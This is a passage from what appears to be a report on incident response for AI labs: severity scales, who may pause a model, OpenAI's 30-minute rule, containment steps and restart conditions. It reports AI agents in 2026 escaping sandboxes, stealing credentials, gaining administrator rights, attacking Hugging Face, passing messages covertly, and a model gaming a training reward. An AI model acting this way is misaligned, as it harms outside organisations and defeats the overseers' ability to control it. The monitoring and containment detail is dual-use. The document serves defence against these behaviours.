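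In a later report, The VOID (2024) found that automation often has the potential to make incidents worse. Facebook's DNS servers withdrew automatically, and Cloudflare's network automatically distributed the bad file. An automatic pause for agents is still worth having, but a lab should test what else it stops and whether the responders' tools keep running.

### What companies leave out

Published postmortems are a poor sample of incidents, because companies have little reason to publicize a failure that customers never noticed. When Verica launched its database, only a quarter of the reports identified a root cause, and fewer than 1% examined a near miss. This gap is serious for an AI lab, because its most useful warnings may come from near misses like the May sighting, and other labs will rarely hear about them.

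Companies also choose how much to disclose about the incidents they do publish. Facebook declined to tell Communications of the ACM anything more about the faulty checking tool. Knight's failure is public in such detail because a regulator investigated it. Knight settled without admitting or denying the regulator's findings.

The reported times are also inexact. Prince gives the start of Cloudflare's outage as 11:20 in one place and 11:28 in another. GitLab first reported that the database copy fell behind at 22:00, but its postmortem gives the time as about 23:00. For Google, TheNote's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) summarizes an interim report that put the outage at three hours, while *Google Cloud incident* (2025), from the status-page tracker Pingoru, counts 7 hours 27 minutes until Google marked it resolved. These differences don't change the comparison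 between diagnosis and mitigation, but they would matter when ranking companies by speed.

Researchers with access to internal records avoid some of this bias but introduce another. *How to Fight Production Incidents* (Satarin, 2023) summarizes a study of 152 serious incidents at Microsoft Teams, which included only incidents with a complete postmortem. Chen and colleagues likewise limited their closer analysis to incidents with a detailed root cause. Both studies therefore leave out incidents that nobody managed to explain, which may be the ones most like a model behaving strangely.

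### Where a model differs from a software fault

A software fault does not adapt to the repair. When Cloudflare replaced the bad file, the crashes stopped, and engineers could judge the fix by watching the errors fall. OpenAI's repair of Artifactory in July 2026 also seemed to work, until agents in new runs found another way out, possibly without knowing about the repair. The absence of new problems is therefore much weaker evidence that an incident is over when a model caused it than when a software fault did.

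Rollback is also less reliable for a model than for ordinary software. An earlier version of a program usually lacks the new bug, but an earlier checkpoint of a model may already have the tendency that caused the trouble. A lab needs to test the checkpoint for that tendency before restoring it, and the testing takes longer than reinstalling old software.

When a model is acting against its developers, a partial fix can make the rest of the problem harder to find. If responders cancel one of several stolen credentials while the agents are still running, the agents may switch to another that nobody is watching. An ordinary outage doesn't carry this risk. Cloudflare's workaround at 13:05 helped some customers and didn't make the remaining fault harder to find. With a model, it is safer to stop all the runs first and then close the agents' access routes one by one.

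A lab also has to be more careful than GitLab was about working in public. While restoring a deleted database, GitLab kept its recovery notes in an open document and streamed the work on YouTube to as many as 5,000 viewers at a time. This did little harm in a data-loss incident, but agents with internet access could read a lab's notes, so the lab should wait until the agents have stopped before it shares that much detail.

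## From alert to pause: severity levels and who may stop the model

A lab can stop a suspected model first and investigate afterwards only if its responders know what they may stop without approval. An on-call engineer who can end one agent's run, but needs a vice-president's approval to end the whole test, may spend the first hour trying to reach the vice-president. A severity scale prevents this delay by setting in advance whom the lab calls for each kind of incident and what those people may stop on their own.

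### Four severity levels

The triggers for each level should be events that a responder can see in a log, because people can argue about anything vaguer while the model keeps running. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, left room for such an argument in July 2026. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that the company had committed to pausing development if a model reached the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. After the attack on Hugging Face, an expert quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) thought a plain reading of the "Critical" definition covered the models involved. But that reading can be disputed, because the definition requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether the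 models met the definition.

In the illustrative scale below, any one trigger is enough to reach a level.

| Level | Triggers | People called | Widest stop, and who may order it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent cheats on its task, or tries to get past a restriction and fails. | The owner of the run, in working hours | That agent's run: the owner, or any employee who sees the problem |
| 2 | An agent gets out of its sandbox, uses a credential nobody issued for the task, or exchanges messages with agents it should be isolated from. | The on-call security engineer and alignment researcher, at any hour | The whole evaluation, or the training task involved: either of the two |
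| 3 | Agents gain administrator rights over a shared system, run code on another organization's computers, or alter records that responders rely on. | The incident commander and the leads | All use of the model family, including derivative models: the commander |
| 4 | Weights leave the lab's systems, agents obtain access to weights or monitoring tools, or agents keep running after a stop. | The executive sponsor and legal adviser as well | Training of the model family: the commander |

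Each person may also order any narrower stop. Anyone in the company may raise the level, but only the commander may lower it, and must write down why. The head of the affected project can object afterwards but can't veto a stop. If a Level 3 trigger appears and the commander on the rota doesn't answer within ten minutes, the on-call responder takes command, as in ICS, and can order the wider stop.

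Level 2 is the hardest level to apply to a hacking test, because the agents are supposed to break into things. Responders need a written scope that lists what the agents may attack. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside organizations that test its models to put such a scope in every prompt. They should also give it to a monitoring system, which ends the run and tells a person if an agent goes outside the scope.

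On this scale, the message board that an OpenAI team saw in May and the alert of 27 June were both Level 2 incidents. Either on-call responder could have stopped the work involved without asking anyone. The takeover of Artifactory that responders discovered on 5 July was Level 3, so the commander could have stopped the whole model family as well as repairing the server.

In July, OpenAI widened its stops in roughly the same order, but over six days. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the test completely on 20 July. By 23 July, OpenAI says, it had reported that all work with the model family was shut down. It stopped training the internal model and its derivatives on 25 July. Some of this delay was reasonable, since responders first had to work out which models were involved. But agents had stolen credentials for the company's monitoring tool within three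 hours of the first alert, and under this severity scale the commander could have stopped training as soon as anyone discovered the theft.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the July attack, OpenAI adopted a default-to-pause rule, under which activity stops unless responders clear the alert within a set time. The process starts with automated monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. These search the agent's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards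 a model for succeeding at tasks. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

The next steps depend on people, and OpenAI sets them out in its technical report:

- OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring surfaces something concerning.
- The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff 24 hours a day. Those who answer may end the experiment.
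- If the paged teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page within a short period.

The company's eventual goal, according to OpenAI, is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

Together, the two half-hours could let agents keep acting for an hour after the monitoring flags them. At the rate Hugging Face recorded in July, that would be about 160 actions. The stop itself is much quicker. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks models across the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Model output also stops if the system goes down, so agents would gain nothing by disabling it. A lab with a switch this fast should concentrate on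 shortening the hour before it is used. It should also keep testing the switch. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in an incident that September.

The rule is much better than what OpenAI had in June, but another lab shouldn't copy its wording exactly. OpenAI presents it as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, whereas the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a separate cybersecurity tool. The rule should cover every serious alert, including one from an employee who notices something odd. "The relevant activity" is also unclear, since it could mean one run or a whole evaluation. People under pressure will probably choose the narrower reading unless a severity scale specifies the scope.

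The most important term to define is "false positive". A lab should treat an alert as false only if the activity didn't happen or the written scope of the test allowed it. The alert of 27 June was accurate, because agents were probing the network. The on-call staff traced the probing to ExploitGym, which explained the alert but didn't show that it was false. Under this definition, they would have had to pause ExploitGym in June, however well they understood what the agents were doing.

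Reviewers can also be too quick to dismiss a warning. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissal. A lab could also require someone outside the project to agree before anyone dismisses a severe alert.

When an agent in Anthropic's own hacking tests aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, an automated classifier now blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a sensible default for a single agent, because a mistaken stop wastes only one run. Letting software shut down a whole model family would be riskier, because a faulty monitor could halt most of a lab's research. A reasonable compromise is to let software stop one run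 immediately, and the whole evaluation if nobody answers the alert within ten minutes, but leave wider stops to people.

### Whether the new monitoring would have caught the July attack

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The times in its technical report make it possible to check whether this is plausible. Taking the breach as the moment when a Hugging Face server first returned confidential settings, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, the agents had already done the following:

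| Activity | Time before the breach |
|---|---|
| Reached the internet (8 July, 00:06) | 76 hours 32 minutes |
| Started the new message board (8 July, 16:01) | 60 hours 37 minutes |
| Ran code in a Modal customer's application (9 July, 08:30) | 44 hours 8 minutes |
| Posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials (10 July, 09:41) | 18 hours 57 minutes |

The claim would therefore still hold if the monitoring had missed the first two events but caught the third. Even if staff had needed the full hour to be notified and decide, they would have paused the test about 43 hours before the breach. This would have protected Hugging Face but not the Modal customer. Catching only the stolen credentials would have been too late to support the claim, unless OpenAI counts the breach from the first command that agents ran on a Hugging Face server, which came more than 11 hours later.

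So the timing is easily possible. It is less certain that the monitoring would have worked, because OpenAI tuned it with the attack in mind. The outside investigation did not check the claim, because the scope Greenblatt describes did not include confirming statements in OpenAI's report. OpenAI's technical report gives no false-alarm rate for the monitoring. A monitor that paged staff about every hacking test would also have caught the July agents, but staff would soon have started ignoring it.

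A fairer test would mix a large sample of ordinary runs with incidents that OpenAI did not use to improve the monitors. An outside reviewer could then count the incidents the monitors missed and the false alarms.

Even a perfect monitor would only have paged staff, and the alert of 27 June did not stop the test. The claim about July therefore depends at least as much on whether staff would have followed the new rule as on whether the monitoring would have detected the agents.

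### When a stop is worth its cost

Responders usually have to act before they know whether an alert is serious, so the lab needs to decide how likely serious harm must be to justify a stop. Let *p* be the probability that continuing will lead to a serious loss, *L* the size of that loss and *C* the loss from stopping. The expected loss from continuing is *p* × *L*, so the lab should stop when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*.

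Suppose that stopping a model family costs $2 million and would prevent a loss of $500 million. Stopping is then justified if the chance of that loss is above 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4%. A responder who is 99% sure that nothing serious will happen should still stop the model, because the remaining 1% is more than twice that threshold.

At 0.4%, one stop in 250 prevents a loss. The 250 stops together cost $500 million, the same as the loss prevented, so the lab breaks even.

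The threshold depends on how much the lab stops. The figures below are also illustrative. The loss in each row is the harm that this stop would prevent but a narrower one would not.

| Stop | Cost | Loss prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's run | $500 | $1 million | 0.05% |
| One evaluation | $50,000 | $50 million | 0.1% |
| All use of a model family | $2 million | $500 million | 0.4% |
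| Training | $20 million | $1 billion | 2% |

Wider stops need stronger evidence, but even the widest is worthwhile at a probability that most people would call remote. These thresholds apply only if the stop prevents all the damage. If agents have already done half of it, the $2 million stop prevents only $250 million, and the probability needed to justify it doubles to 0.8%.

A lab can easily underestimate the loss by counting only its own share. In July much of the harm fell on Hugging Face. If the lab in the example expected to pay only $50 million of the $500 million, it would wait until the probability reached 4%, ten times the correct threshold. The people who set the triggers should count harm to outsiders in full.

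Even the lab's own losses can exceed the cost of a stop. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, as Forlini reported. This is two to seven times the cost of the $2 million stop, before counting staff time, legal costs or any harm to Hugging Face.

Stopping a model may cost less than it seems, because the computers can do other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the company restricted its Astra model on 7 August, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% within the training work it analysed, but increased use by other models made up about 85% of the drop. If the $2 million in the example were all for idle computers, and 85% of them were given other work, the stop would cost only $300,000 and the threshold would fall to 0.06%. This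 estimate leaves out the cost of releasing a model late, which may well be the larger part. It also does not apply to every kind of stop. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its sandboxes, and reinforcement learning then fell sharply because all the models depended on that service.

A responder who has just been woken by a page can't tell a probability of 0.4% from one of 0.2%, so the calculation is more useful to the people who write the triggers. They can check whether at least one in 250 past alerts of each kind could have led to a serious loss, and turn the answer into a rule for responders to follow.

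### What false alarms cost

Low thresholds produce many false alarms, and the lab should work out whether it can tolerate them. Suppose its monitors send 40 severe pages a month, all of them false. Responders clear 30 within half an hour each, without pausing anything. The other ten each lead to a three-hour pause, or 30 hours in total. If all the pauses affect the same project, it loses about 4% of the month. If three people answer each page, they spend 60 hours on the initial checks and another 90 during the pauses, which is close to one full-time job.

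The lab could instead pause at the start of every page. The project would then lose 50 hours a month instead of 30, but agents would stop half an hour earlier each time. For a hacking test, with no customer waiting for the result, the earlier stop seems worth the extra 20 hours a month. Level 3 and 4 alerts also justify an immediate pause, since fast-moving harm can do great damage in half an hour, as it did at Knight Capital. The 30-minute wait is more suitable for a Level 2 alert in ordinary research.

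The size of each pause matters more than the number of pages. If each of the ten uncleared alerts stopped a whole model family at $2 million, false alarms would cost $20 million a month, and managers would soon look for ways to weaken the rule. The first stop should therefore be no wider than the trigger requires. After six months, the lab in the example would have had 240 false alarms and no real one, and a $2 million stop would barely be worth its cost. The lab should then make the trigger more precise, which is safer than telling staff to take the same pages less seriously.

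Frequent pages also tire responders. Google's book on site reliability engineering recommends at most two incidents per 12-hour shift, because each takes about six hours including the follow-up. Forty pages a month, spread over 60 shifts, average well below that limit. But one evaluation with thousands of agents could produce all 40 in one night, so the monitoring should combine alerts from the same evaluation into one page.

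### The disconnect button on the Deepwater Horizon

When the Deepwater Horizon exploded, its crew had an emergency disconnect button that was supposed to seal the well and release the rig from it. Two employees of the rig's owner, Transocean, shared command. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to the well, and the captain was in charge when it was moving or during an emergency.

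According to the presidential commission on the spill, the crew member responsible for the disconnect said pressing the button required permission. The chief engineer asked a visiting Transocean manager, who said yes. Somebody on the bridge then shouted that the installation manager had to approve, and the installation manager, who had been injured in the explosion, shouted back to go ahead. The crew pressed the button about seven minutes after the first explosion. The Coast Guard found that the confusion over command may have affected the decision to disconnect.

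The disconnect failed, probably because the explosion had already damaged the connection to the equipment on the seabed. A quicker decision might not have helped, but nobody on the bridge knew that while they were sorting out who could approve the disconnect.

Authority on the rig depended on whether there was an emergency, so the crew had to agree that there was one before they knew who was in charge. A lab would recreate this problem if its research department controlled evaluations on ordinary days and its security department took over during a security incident. On 27 June, staff would first have had to decide whether agents passing notes in a hacking test counted as a security incident. Whoever answers the page should have the power to stop the model, however the event is classified. The lab can be much stricter about who approves a restart, because there is time to discuss it while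 the model is off.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their own work during 2026.

| Developer | What it stopped | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview | February | Discarded three days of training |
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | April | About a month |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models | After its July incidents | Briefly for internal tests; both internal and external tests had resumed by 31 August |
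| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | After its July incidents | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Internal use of a long-running model | Before 20 July | Length not published |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for release | After the July attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | After the July attack | Still on hold on 26 August |

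Anthropic made its February decision after Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint saved before the model learned these habits and changed the training environments, the simulated tasks it practises on.

Before the April freeze, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It had also sometimes accidentally trained models on their chain of thought, which could teach them to hide their reasoning. During the freeze, it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. The freeze applied to changes in the environments, so it didn't necessarily halt training.

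The two-week pause at OpenAI is well documented. OpenAI announced it on 18 August, and Forlini reported it the same day after a press briefing. Both accounts depend on what the company said, but its later figures on computing power are consistent with them. The pause was partial, as smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI said it was also slowing down because of preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level of hacking ability.

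Forlini calls this the first time OpenAI paused aspects of AI development over safety. It may have been the first such pause in training, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier pause in a model's internal use. Staff had told the model to post its results only on the company's chat service, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published them on a public website. OpenAI withdrew the model, added monitoring that can pause a session, and then restored limited access for staff.

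OpenAI paused training again in September. TechSpot reported that the company's incident report linked this pause to a model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September.

### Commercial pressure

A lab that pauses for weeks may lose ground to rivals that keep going. The day after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The two statements can both be true, since Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's. But if companies treat a rival's pause as an embarrassment, their own staff may be more reluctant to order one.

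Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that getting safety right matters more than any company's momentum, as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, had given reasons to doubt that a developer would act on such a view. He imagined a lab whose models do almost all its research. One of them tries to start an unmonitored copy of itself with access to the weights, and fails only by luck. The head of the lab is alarmed, but others can reply that models often do strange things and that one episode proves little. With competitors close behind, the lab may keep using the model.

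The events of 2026 partly support this argument. In June, OpenAI's staff caught agents breaking their restrictions and let the test continue. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company shut down the model mainly responsible within a week of the alert. But that model was an internal prototype that few employees used and OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, stayed on sale. This may well have been the right decision, because customers get a version with safeguards that the test had switched off. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. Still, the incident didn't show whether OpenAI would withdraw a model it earns money from.

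A default-to-pause rule helps because the people who want to continue have to make the case for it, and the model is stopped while they do. In Shlegeris's example, by contrast, the worried head of the lab has to persuade everyone else. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a similar rule for long training runs, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

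Separating short pauses from long ones also helps. A three-hour pause doesn't give rivals much of an advantage, so responders can order one without thinking about competition. A pause of several weeks is a business decision as well as a safety decision, so the executive sponsor and the board should be involved. The model should stay off while they decide, so that a slow discussion doesn't leave it running by default.

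Agreements between labs could make long pauses less damaging to the company that pauses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace of development across labs and countries. Anthropic has called for a lawful and verifiable mechanism. But an emergency plan has to work without such a mechanism, because a lab can't wait for its competitors to agree before it stops an agent that is attacking another company.

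### Protecting people who stop work by mistake

With a threshold of 0.4%, a responder who follows the rule perfectly can stop the model unnecessarily 249 times out of 250. A lab that punishes unnecessary stops would therefore punish people for following its rule. Even without formal punishment, an engineer whose stop has set a senior colleague back three weeks may hesitate the next time.

In 2013 the US offshore safety regulator began requiring oil companies to give all personnel the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. The rule can't remove the social pressure not to use that authority, but it gives workers something to cite when a manager complains.

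A lab should make a similar promise in writing, signed by the chief executive. The promise should protect anyone who recorded the trigger they saw, stopped no more than their level allowed and told the commander promptly. Reviewers should judge the stop by what the person knew at the time. The promise would not cover deliberate misuse, such as stopping a rival team's experiment. Someone who repeatedly stops work in good faith but for poor reasons probably needs better training or clearer triggers.

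The lab should also pay for stops from a central budget and extend the affected project's deadlines. If the project has to cover the costs and make up the lost time itself, its managers will have a reason to discourage the next stop, regardless of the policy.

People who let an activity continue should have to record their reasons too. Otherwise, a responder who stops an activity can be blamed for the visible disruption, while one who dismisses an alert leaves nothing to review. With both kinds of decision on record, the lab can compare them each quarter. If there have been hundreds of alerts and no unnecessary stops, responders are probably waiting for proof before they act.

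## Containing the model and deciding when to restart

Stopping a model's runs is only the first part of containing it. Agents can leave behind programs, accounts and credentials that keep working after the runs end, and the same weights may be running somewhere responders haven't looked. Greenblatt found that, in July 2026, agents set up programs that would report back to the message board after the agents had finished.

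### The order of containment

In the table below, nobody confirms their own work, because a tired responder can easily mistake giving an order for getting it done.

| Step | Who carries it out | Who confirms it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the runs and block new ones | Operations lead | Investigation lead: network traffic and computing use show nothing still active |
| 2. Cut network access | Operations lead | Safety officer: test connections to outside addresses and other internal systems fail |
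| 3. Revoke credentials | Operations lead | Investigation lead: the systems refuse every credential the agents held |
| 4. Remove accounts and footholds | Operations lead | Investigation lead: a new search finds no account or program that staff can't explain |
| 5. Lock the weights | Operations lead | Evidence lead: the locked copy is intact and only named people can open it |
| 6. Find and stop other checkpoints and derivative models | Planning lead finds them, operations lead stops them | Investigation lead: a search of storage and running services finds nothing missing from the list |
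| 7. Check outside systems | Liaison officer | The owner of each system, from its own logs |
| 8. Rebuild from clean sources | Operations lead | Safety officer: every component comes from a source the agents couldn't change |

The commander can announce that the lab's own systems are contained once the people in the last column have confirmed the first six steps.

Operations can stop the runs and cut the network at the same time. A lab gains little by delaying this to watch what the agents want, as security teams sometimes do with human intruders, because it already has the agents' transcripts. If agents may have reached the weights, the lab should lock the weights before doing anything else on the list except stopping the runs.

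A lab should revoke credentials before it deletes accounts, because some credentials can create new accounts. On 13 July agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrators' credentials. Six days later, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found the key where earlier agents had left it and made themselves administrators again. Deleting accounts would have achieved little while that key still worked. Waiting for credentials to expire would have been no better, since agents had also obtained some that lasted a year. If each of the 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July took ten minutes to replace by hand, one person would need about 160 hours, so a lab needs software that can replace credentials in bulk.

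The lab rebuilds its systems last, after the evidence lead has copied the old ones. In July, agents replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's store with one they controlled. OpenAI found no sign that anything had run the replacement, but a rebuild that used images from that store could have installed it.

### The first hour

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* sets a useful minimum for speed. A company should be able to take at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the root cause. It should then broaden the fix over the first 24 hours and correct the root cause over the following days or weeks.

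Microsoft focused mainly on models that produce harmful text, so its examples of a first action include blocking bad inputs and turning on content filters. Neither would do much about an agent that is already inside another company's servers. For a misbehaviour incident, a lab should be ready to stop every run of the model within the hour.

The 60 minutes also start at declaration, so a company can meet the standard by declaring late. Even OpenAI's slow stop on 19 July might have met it, since the company hasn't published when it declared an incident. A lab should count from the alert instead. That is a demanding target even under OpenAI's newer rules, which allow up to an hour before a pause.

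### OpenAI's record from 19 to 29 July

OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to follow most of the containment.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 20 July, first hours | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and shut down six groups of containers they had started | Under a day |
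| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all; cut the research sandboxes' outgoing network access | About a day |
| By 23 July | Locked the weights; had reports that all work with the model family had stopped | 4 days |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives | 6 days |
| 29 July | Shut down a further checkpoint from the same family | 10 days |

OpenAI removed most of the agents' access within about a day of the alert. It also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, began rebuilding the affected cluster and its storage, and eventually removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes. This response was far more thorough than the repair of 5 and 6 July.

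Finding every copy of the model took much longer. The entries for 23 and 25 July are hard to reconcile, because if all work with the model family had stopped by the 23rd, nothing should have been left to stop two days later. OpenAI writes that the workloads "were reported shut down", so the reports may have been incomplete. An independent check on the 23rd would have shown what was still running.

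On 28 July OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. The next day it shut down the further checkpoint. The announcement may still have been accurate, since the checkpoint could have belonged to another model in the family, but outsiders would reasonably have concluded that containment was complete. OpenAI calls the checkpoint "low-traffic", which suggests that something was still using it occasionally. Responders who search for copies by their activity will tend to find the least active ones last.

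By then, OpenAI had identified four accounts on four outside services that agents had entered as part of the Hugging Face attack. The agents used one account to relay traffic and stage files, used another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI also found a few accounts that agents had accessed during other evaluations, which it might have missed if it had searched only the runs involved in the attack.

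### An inventory of copies and descendants

Responders can't reliably find every copy of a model during an emergency, because there may be hundreds. Suppose a lab saves 40 checkpoints during one training run. Researchers pick five of them, train four variants from each, and save ten checkpoints of every variant. The model family then has 240 checkpoints. If the lab stores two copies of each, responders have 480 copies to find. At five minutes per copy, that would take one person 40 hours.

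A lab should therefore keep an inventory that lists, for each checkpoint:

- the checkpoint it came from, and any models trained from its weights or outputs
- where every copy is stored, and who can open it
- what is running it now, and with which credentials
- which customers and internal tools depend on it

Software should create an inventory entry whenever a training run saves a checkpoint, since researchers in a hurry will forget. Better still, the lab can configure its computers not to run weights that aren't in the inventory. The inventory's owner should also search storage once a month for unlisted files large enough to be weights.

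It's harder to decide which of the suspect model's descendants to stop. A model trained from the suspect's weights may well have inherited the tendency, so responders should stop it immediately. A model trained only on some of the suspect's outputs is less likely to have it, and the lab could take away its tools and test it before deciding whether to stop it. OpenAI now plans to run alignment tests on models it uses only to teach other models, which should make these decisions easier.

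Stopping one model family may not be enough, because agents from another family taking the same test can continue its agents' work. The agents that regained administrator rights on 19 July were running on a model from the same family as Astra, and a list of the research model's descendants might not have included that model. OpenAI is building tools that can halt work by type of agent, evaluation or type of workload. Responders need to be able to stop agents in these ways as well as by model family.

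### Customers who depend on the model

A developer can withdraw a new model fairly easily. Microsoft pulled its Tay chatbot after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days, before many customers relied on either. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) used these cases to warn that companies might become less willing to withdraw models as more products depended on them.

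An early proposal, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes five kinds of restriction that a developer can combine to contain a model: limits on who uses it, how often, with which features and for what purposes, and complete shutdown. Developers' contracts would give them the right to impose these restrictions. Developers would also agree in advance with safety-critical customers on fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators.

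When a model misbehaves as an agent, taking away its tools is probably the most useful of these restrictions. Customers could still ask it questions, but it could no longer run code or log in to anything. This would break some products, but many others would still work. An older model needs testing for the same tendency before it can serve as a fallback.

Companies and governments have since adopted parts of the proposal. At the end of 2024, Tech Policy Press (2024) still found no clear, actionable plan for handling incidents after release in the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. METR's comparison of company policies lists protecting model weights and setting conditions for halting deployment as common elements, but those conditions concern what a model can do rather than what it has done.

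The legal changes are similar. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including a model evading their control. New York has passed a similar law. China's 2025 guidelines for generative AI services are closer to the 2023 proposal because they cover the whole response, from preparation to recovery, with four levels of severity. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, a draft US bill dated 13 July 2026 would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the government orders it.

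### Response tools that run on the suspect

If a lab's monitors run on the same weights as the misbehaving agents, stopping the whole model family also stops the monitors. The inventory should show this dependency before anyone orders a shutdown. Responders can then stop the agents first and keep the monitors running without tools for a few hours, treating their output as leads to check rather than as evidence.

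The lab also needs a replacement model to help with the investigation. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face was already containing the attack and reconstructing it with open-source models on its own systems. A lab could likewise keep another developer's open-weight model on separate machines, with the response tools already set up to use it. This model will usually be weaker than the lab's own, so investigators will miss more and have to read more transcripts themselves. They should run a drill to measure both effects.

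### A copy outside the lab

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that their restrictions work only while the developer controls access to the model. Once a copy is running on someone else's computers, the lab has to persuade the owner to stop it. Cloud companies are the most useful contacts because they can shut down a customer's machines. The lab should have their emergency numbers in advance.

Often the lab won't know whether a copy got out. Investigators can start by checking how much data left. For illustration, if the weights take up one terabyte, copying them takes just under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but more than 11 days if outgoing data is limited to one megabyte a second. A low limit gives responders time and makes a theft easier to rule out. Investigators need to add up small transfers as well as look for a large one, because in July agents split a stolen archive into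 five encrypted parts before uploading it.

If the totals are large enough to include a complete copy of the weights, the commander should treat the weights as stolen and keep the incident open, even after everything inside the lab has stopped.

### Four conditions for a restart

Four conditions seem reasonable before a lab lets the model run again.

**The lab has explained the cause or limited the harm it could do.** Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without tracing the incident to a single defect. A lab that insisted on a full explanation might never restart. The lab can instead show that the model can't reach anything that matters even if it tries the same thing again. For a hacking test, this could mean using a sandbox with no connection to any shared service.

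**The fix has held against the same model.** The lab should test the fix with the same model, tasks and reduced safeguards, because a better-behaved model might stay contained even if the fix doesn't work. If *n* independent runs produce no escape, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, it could be 1%, which would mean about 100 escapes among 10,000 agents. Even one escape could lead to more, because agents can share what they find. So the lab should also tell its most capable models to break out, which tests the sandbox much harder than waiting to see whether they try.

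**Someone independent has approved it.** The approver should come from outside both the project and the team that made the repair. After a Level 3 or 4 incident, the lab should add an outside reviewer. Similarly, when a participant's illness pauses a vaccine trial, an independent safety board investigates and can recommend restarting, staying stopped, or starting slowly with more tests. Approval can take a long time. AstraZeneca needed it from regulators in five countries to continue one of its COVID-19 trials. A lab can avoid much of the delay by choosing its reviewers in advance.

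**A watch period follows.** Before returning to full scale, the lab might run 50 agents on the first day and 500 on the next two, with people reading a fixed share of the transcripts. It should write down beforehand what would end the watch period and what would shut the test down again, such as any contact with an outside address.

OpenAI's restart on 7 July falls short on the first condition, and nothing it has published shows that it met the others.

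| Condition | OpenAI's restart on 7 July |
|---|---|
| Cause explained or bounded | Not met. Responders knew how agents had become administrators, but their leaders didn't know about the message board, and agents could still reach a shared Artifactory. |
| Fix tested against the same model | No published test. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but OpenAI hasn't described them as a test. |
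| Independent approval | OpenAI hasn't named who approved the restart. |
| Watch period | None published. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents the next day. |

A watch period would probably have helped most. Three days of close monitoring would have covered everything the agents did up to the Modal break-in, which came two days before they compromised Hugging Face. A small trial might have missed the problem, though. About 1,200 of at least 20,000 agents joined the board, or at most 6%, so a random sample of 30 would have had at most an 84% chance of including one of them.

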